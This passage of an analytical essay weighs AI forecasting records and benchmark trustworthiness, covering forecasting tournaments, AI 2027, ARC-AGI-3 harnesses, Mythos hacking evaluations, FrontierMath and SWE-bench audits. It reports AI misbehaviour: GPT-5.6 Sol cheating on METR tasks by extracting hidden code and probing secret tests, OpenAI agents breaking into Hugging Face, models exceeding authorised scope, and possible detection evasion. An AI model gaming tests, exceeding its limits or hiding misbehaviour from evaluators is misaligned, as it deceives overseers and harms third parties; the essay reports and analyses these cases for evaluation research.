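Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How strongly this favors the experts depends on how many separate tests the four results represent. If the results were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities, and the experts would have given the combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If we treat them as a single question and use each group's average probability, 24.6 percent for the experts and 9.7 percent for the superforecasters, the ratio is only about 2.5.

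The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions, where the difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Experts were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may expect a lot of their own field's technology, and may have been right to do so in AI. Two fields are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that the AI experts had seen something the superforecasters missed.

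Some kinds of background did predict accuracy. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the experts and superforecasters, as individuals, did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, so a reader would have gained more by combining the forecasts than by choosing between the groups.

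### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), it warned that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

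Good forecasters respond to news, so raising a forecast doesn't mean the earlier one was a mistake. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of a forecaster's next revision, because a forecaster who knows they will expect more of AI next year should expect more of it now. One upward revision may be chance, but this one looks more like a habit of caution because it followed a tournament in which both groups' AI forecasts had been too low.

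The survey also suggests that optimism may not be a fixed trait of either group. In 2022 the experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did. In 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two exercises had different participants and questions, so the reversal may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

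One of the panel's questions would be hard to score. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that the institute asked members what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose the slow scenario should answer "30 percent" whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure of that share, so the answer doesn't show how probable they think the scenario is.

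### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

The best evidence about the AGI movement itself comes from a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024. It asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part, most of whom had heard of it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw a chance of more than 10 percent that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

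| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
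| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Among the benchmark forecasts, only the one for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high, and the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. If membership of the movement led people to exaggerate what AI can do, most of these forecasts should have been too high. Participants were also overconfident about revenue. Many gave a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer, but only 58 percent of the ranges did. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, which explains part of the error. A forecaster who scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. She had been much too pessimistic about revenue, which is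 the opposite of the mistake critics usually allege.

Epoch AI also compared participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but it was no more accurate. Its average accuracy score was −0.014 and the other group's was 0.059, on a scale where higher is better. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time if the groups were equally accurate.

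This comes close to answering the question directly, but the participants' backgrounds varied little. Since 90 percent of them expected human-level machines by 2040, even those in the "late" group were mostly people an outsider would call believers. The result shows little about how the participants would have compared with people who think AI is a con.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and superintelligence follows within months. The group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), scoring each numerical prediction by how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, progress ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace.

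The individual predictions were more mixed than the overall result. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

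The forecasters graded themselves, so their scoring choices matter. Because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, they averaged over categories rather than over individual predictions. This gave them a lower score than the 75 percent they would otherwise have received, which is some evidence of candour. They had more freedom in grading their forecast of the length of task that models could complete 80 percent of the time. Progress on this measure ran at 66 percent of the pace on a graph they had originally shared, but they had since found an error in the graph. It ran at 104 percent of the pace on a trajectory from their forecasting model, so the same results can count as a clear miss or a hit depending on the comparison.

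The authors also judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. Some of these were easy to get right. They admit, for example, that the scenario's account of how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. One prediction was clearly wrong. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now estimate a lead of two months at most.

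An independent grading would be better evidence, but outsiders have tended to start from the authors' figures. In comments on an assessment at the blog Second Thoughts, a reply from the authors' side said the score for AI's help with research was so low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. The same reply said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. Later reports also put revenue ahead of the scenario, but the company's valuation below it. The scenario had the leading company at $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by 2026. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

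It is also unclear what would count as a failed forecast, because AI 2027 tells a single story without probabilities. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But an author commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027* described the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of aggressiveness. Someone with that view expected slower progress, so they would not be surprised by progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The same result would be evidence that Kokotajlo's forecast was too fast.

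### The sceptics' forecasts

In autumn 2025 the editors of n+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst. They also wrote that the technology's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall" (quoted in Slashdot's *Culture Magazine Urges Professional Writers to Resist AI*). Neither prediction has a date, so nobody can ever prove either one false. But "already slowing" was a claim about the present, and one would expect signs of a stall within a year.

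There have been none on the broadest measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives as the trend since 2024. Transformer also notes that Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 appeared within weeks of the editorial.

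The editors were wrong about AI progress, but they did not dismiss AI's effects. Their editorial, republished by Truthdig as *Large Language Muddle*, opens with the threat of mass unemployment among copywriters, translators and others. One failed forecast in one magazine is also poor evidence about left-wing critics in general, many of whom made no such forecast.

Gary Marcus's record is a better test because he publishes dated predictions and sorts them by confidence. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) said that AGI would not arrive that year, models would keep making things up, and AI agents would be unreliable. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

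That is 94 percent, but the figure means little unless we know what other people expected. Hardly anyone would have disagreed with Marcus's predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue, or that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce within the year. His opponents had made some of the same forecasts. For mid-2025, *AI 2027* described agents that were impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. Marcus and his opponents both took credit when this proved broadly right, so it is no reason to prefer one side to the other.

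Marcus did worse on predictions he was less sure of. He predicted with medium confidence that 2025 could be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. He had already conceded that he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. For 2026, he predicted that people would see 2025 as the peak of the bubble. OpenAI's effort to raise money at a $1.4 trillion valuation counts against this so far. But Marcus allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so it is hard to say when the prediction would have failed.

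He also judged that his main predictions for 2024 were right, "with a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3 model. He had described that year's progress as incremental, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 percent. A grader could reasonably mark him down for this only by counting the announcement rather than waiting for the public release.

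### Choosing whom to count

A writer can try to discredit the AI industry by quoting Musk, or its critics by quoting n+1, but neither quotation shows how accurate the rest of the group was. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its whole forecasting record. By its own grading, its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Someone quoting selectively from that list could present ten hits or ten misses.

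Even a complete record can't be judged without a comparison. The editors chose the questions and marked their own answers, and whether a hit rate of 48 percent is good depends on how bold the forecasts were.

A forecaster who is picked out for success after the event may just have been lucky. If 400 people answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one or two would get all eight right. Their backgrounds might then seem to explain their success, even though it was luck. Agreement among forecasters also counts for less if they did not work separately, and the same is true of signatures on an open letter.

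### What experts know and what they fear

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so people often judge the forecasters by what they have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether what experts have read is connected with what they believe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, then said how far they agreed with nine statements.

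About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Field found a larger contrast with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

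Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin, because a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and worry may lead people to read about AI safety rather than the reverse. People who know a subject's vocabulary can also be more likely to believe in it when it is false, as with astrology.

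Part of the survey bears on which came first. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. Reading for a few minutes isn't the same as knowing a subject well, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them.

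The sample limits what the survey can show about groups. Only about one person in ten replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to. Roughly ten participants worked on safety, mostly from a fellowship programme that also funded the research. The answers to at least one question don't support the theory that optimists have left universities for industry. When Field asked whether existing methods could produce AGI, academics averaged 2.40 on a five-point scale, people in industry 2.29, and safety researchers 3.57.

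The survey therefore offers some evidence that background and belief are correlated, but none about whose beliefs are accurate. Safety researchers may worry because they understand the danger better, or because they have spent years among people who worry. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the other respondents about machine-learning concepts, so each group could argue that the other was less informed.

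### From benchmarks to catastrophe

A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The AI Digest forecasters predicted the RE-Bench score almost exactly, but they could still be wrong about when AI will automate research. RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Scores on OSWorld's computer tasks nearly tripled in 2025, but that same year OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu, as Newport recounts in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*

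The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe than the worst. Accuracy on a short-term question, such as one about a mathematics medal, therefore doesn't give a forecaster special authority on human extinction.

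More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but some may barely help anyone decide which group to trust. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the transhumanist philosopher, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1 percent, and experts gave it 9 percent. If he has, the experts will have given the right answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, which both groups thought much more likely, the superforecasters will have given the right answer only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99 percent against 91 percent).

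## Can tests settle a claim about AI whoever makes it?

A test can settle a claim about AI if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong and outsiders can see how the test was run. Once the result is known, the background of whoever made the claim no longer bears on whether it is true. But somebody designs, owns and pays for every test, so people who distrust a developer can ask the same questions about the tester. People asking those questions uncovered a serious conflict of interest behind one mathematics benchmark. Most of the known faults in the tests themselves were found by checking the test items one by one.

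### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation uses ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games, to test how well AI systems learn unfamiliar rules. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

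ARC Prize had run Astra through two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and OpenAI's software condenses long histories so the model can still use its earlier work.

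| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing companies, because every company's model plays through the same plain interface. The 99.9 percent score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Those features mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent through the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

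People can reasonably disagree about which condition is fairer. A person playing the games remembers earlier turns without taking notes, which is an argument for the adapter. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

But it is a mistake to compare scores across the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, still about eight times as high.

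OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed histories, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI's model had just done badly, so the company had an obvious motive to blame the test, and a reader could have dismissed the complaint for that reason. But OpenAI had named two specific settings, and ARC Prize's later runs with Astra confirmed that such settings matter a great deal.

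Even 99.9 percent doesn't show that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, so the result is strong evidence that Astra learns such games quickly. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the work people do has neither.

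### Was Claude Mythos marketing?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and suggested that its skill at hacking made it too dangerous to release to the public. Some observers suspected that this was marketing. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, called the model "much-hyped". Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post on an Airbus security blog, told security architects to look past the marketing and focus on the burdens the model would place on them.

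The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that governments wanted independent verification. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to Mythos. It could compare Mythos with earlier models because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The second kind is a simulated attack. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.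 Mythos failed to finish another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

Readers drew different conclusions from the same results. Willison (2026) said they supported Anthropic's claims about finding security vulnerabilities, while Quinn said it was still unclear whether Mythos was a fundamental threat to cybersecurity. Both can be right, because the institute had shown that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses on its own but had not tested whether it posed such a threat. Deciding whether Anthropic's announcement was marketing would not have helped answer either question. A company can advertise a real ability, and Mythos would have finished the same 3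 attempts out of 10 even if Anthropic had cared only about publicity.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence, since no model had finished it before.

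OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as Mythos in April. Someone who thought Anthropic had exaggerated how exceptional its model was could fairly cite this result. But it also means that two rival companies had built models with this ability, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's publicists made it up.

Distrust of Anthropic was a good reason to ask for an outside test, but it did not show that the company's claims about Mythos's skills were wrong. The main limit on the result was the difference between the simulated networks and real ones. Readers could also distrust the institute, since a body that studies the dangers of AI becomes more important when it finds some. But it published the number of attempts, the computing budget and which defences the simulations lacked, so readers can take those into account without guessing at its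 motives.

### Who had the answers to FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Capabilities Index. Keeping the problems private is meant to ensure that models have not been trained on them. After OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, it emerged that the company had paid for the test.

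Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. Epoch received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and at first it did not mention OpenAI's access. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that nobody had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Epoch conceded that many of them had not known. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

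The argument from origins was useful here because knowing who had paid for FrontierMath led people to ask who could see the answers. OpenAI, which made o3, had access to them. That changed how much weight o3's score deserved, especially for readers who had assumed the test was kept secret from AI developers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally.

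That does not show that OpenAI used it. According to a press report carried by BusinessGhana, o3 scored lower in a third-party test and OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound. OpenAI's chief research officer had said at the launch that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used an unusually large amount of computing on each problem. This could explain a gap between the two results without any leak.

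OpenAI gets the questions for the 50 reserved problems but not their solutions, so if its models did much better on the other 250, a leak would be a plausible explanation. Only a large gap would mean much, because for a model that solves a quarter of the problems, chance alone can move a score on 50 problems by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a different fault. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42 percent by the corrected edition in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350. Mathematicians can make such errors whoever funds a test, so asking about the funding would not have uncovered them.

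The funding does bear on the correction. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work with OpenAI in 2026. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as mistakes, so repairing it tends to raise the scores of the strongest models, some of which OpenAI makes. This is a reason to want outside mathematicians to check the changes, though not a reason to prefer the faulty version. They can check only the few problems that Epoch has published, because Epoch cannot share the OpenAI-owned problems without the company's written permission.

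### When a developer audits the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in published software. An AI model gets a description of each bug and has to repair the program, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers screened it for unfair tasks. AI developers widely used it to advertise their models.

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. For its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. For example, one task's tests required a new function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name.

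OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the human programmer's fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled details that they could have learned only in training.

Unfair tests lower scores, while remembered answers raise them. About 82 of the 138 tasks were faulty, or 16 percent of the full 500, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84 percent. The faulty tasks may partly explain why the 88 percent predicted by AI Digest's forecasters was too high.

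OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, then examined that as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249 in a separate review. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

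OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and could gain by discrediting one that favours its rivals. That is a good reason to check its audits. The SWE-bench Verified tasks are public, so anyone can look for "get_annotation" in the description. The company reported that its own model had seen answers, and it retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Both admissions make the audits more credible than an attack on a competitor's results would be. OpenAI found the faults by reading the tasks and the failed attempts, without needing a theory about who had made the benchmarks or why.

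### Who pays the testers?

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies do give it access to their models and significant free use. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute.

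Epoch AI has closer ties to the industry. Besides its work for OpenAI, it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. Its largest listed donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder that was an early backer of OpenAI. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022.

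A critic of the AGI movement can therefore say that these evaluators are more independent of the companies than of the movement. People who fear powerful AI helped to fund both, and such people might find impressive results easier to believe. This suspicion is reasonable, but it can be tested. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial the organisation ran, in which experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. An evaluator that wanted to exaggerate AI's abilities would have had little reason to publish that result.

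Agreement between evaluators needs the same scrutiny. The AI Security Institute points out that its estimate of how fast AI's hacking skills are growing is close to METR's estimate for software work in general. One organization helps fund the other, but they used different tasks, so METR's result is still largely separate evidence.

Funding probably has more influence on which questions researchers ask. METR's donors want to know whether people could lose control of AI, and its best-known measurements are of software tasks. A hospital that wants to know whether a model works well for patients who speak little English will learn almost nothing from those measurements, however carefully METR made them.

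### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's usual measure is the 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid small programs in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR had to decide how to count these attempts.

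| How to count a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent (three out of five) if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The first rule puts the horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two put it above.

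The right rule depends on what one wants to know. An employer who needs a working program should count cheating as failure. Someone responsible for computer security might worry more about the cheating, because extracting hidden code is itself a skill. To measure the ability the tasks were meant to test, one would have to know whether Sol could have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on. Leaving those attempts out makes Sol look too good if it cheated only where it was stuck, while counting them as failures makes it look too weak if it often cheated on tasks it could have solved.

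Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Readers could see this problem without knowing who funds METR, because METR described it. Who was involved does matter for METR's conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, because METR based it partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to review and approve the published account. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. So a reader can take METR's word for how Sol performed on its tasks, but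 the comparison with other leading models relies partly on OpenAI.

### Do benchmarks show general ability?

The repairs that OpenAI and Epoch made to their tests do not answer a deeper objection, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues, including Bender and Hanna, raised in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms contain an arbitrary selection of things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers treat benchmarks as if they were similarly complete. A set of labelled photographs or language exercises is a finite selection that particular people made for particular reasons, so a high score on it cannot establish a general ability to see or to understand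 language. Bender's 2026 objection to inferring "reasoning" from finite benchmarks continues this argument about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

The objection is right that a benchmark score cannot prove a model has the ability being tested. This is true of ARC-AGI-3, as its designers accept, and would be true of a benchmark with no errors, leaks or sponsor. But the objection does not show that the model lacks the ability, because a partial test is still some evidence. If a model passes many tests that have little in common, its success is harder to explain by the peculiarities of any one of them.

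A better reply comes from work that nobody designed as a test, such as mathematics research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to admit using AI, and authors can overrate the help. But these mathematicians were trying to prove theorems rather than measure a model, and they put their own names to the results.

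Epoch has also built a test that resembles such work, a collection of unsolved problems launched in July 2026 and described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A computer program checks each proposed solution, and a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts in the main results. No model can have memorised an answer that nobody knows, so this test removes the worry about the first FrontierMath. OpenAI has an interest here too, since Epoch lists work on the checking program among its engagements with the company. But a mathematician who distrusts the program can read the solution.

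The AI Security Institute's simulated networks were easier to hack than real ones, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company that had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The break-in shows that AI agents can hack outside simulations, though not how often such attacks would succeed.

Evidence from real work can also count against AI, as METR's trial with programmers did, although the trial used tools from early 2025 and so is weak evidence about current ones. It gives a reason to doubt anyone who judges a tool's usefulness by how helpful it feels, including the mathematicians who credit AI in their papers. Neither kind of evidence establishes "general intelligence", but employers, mathematicians and security officers usually need an answer to a narrower question.

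### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Critics of AI companies often say that warnings about the technology's dangers are disguised advertisements. They sometimes call such warnings "criti-hype", a word from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech. Vinsel originally complained that many critics accepted the sellers' inflated account of a new technology and turned its promises into threats, which helped to spread the hype. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he adds that progressive academics prefer to study fashionable technologies that few people yet use rather than things already causing harm.

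Bristow and colleagues make this point about companies: a company that warns about its product also advertises the product's power. That may be a reason to ignore the warning, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is unreal. People who dismissed Anthropic's warning about Mythos as advertising still had the AI Security Institute's results to consider.

Actions that cost a company money are harder to dismiss than warnings, which cost almost nothing to issue. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales and lets its competitors move ahead.

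OpenAI's reason was also embarrassing. It had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model on the launch page, citing its own test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Weeks later, OpenAI was holding back Astra's successor over the same kind of behaviour. This admission against interest is more convincing than a general statement that AI could be dangerous. Before Astra was released, METR had given a reason for caution about scores like Astra's zero. It wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

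OpenAI may have had other reasons for the decision. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had to consider lawsuits and regulators as well as safety, and a delay can attract publicity. Outsiders also can't test the unreleased model themselves. The shelving is still fairly good evidence that OpenAI saw a real problem, and it counts against the claim that the company's talk of danger is only salesmanship. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra is powerful, because a model can act outside the limits set for it without being especially good at anything.
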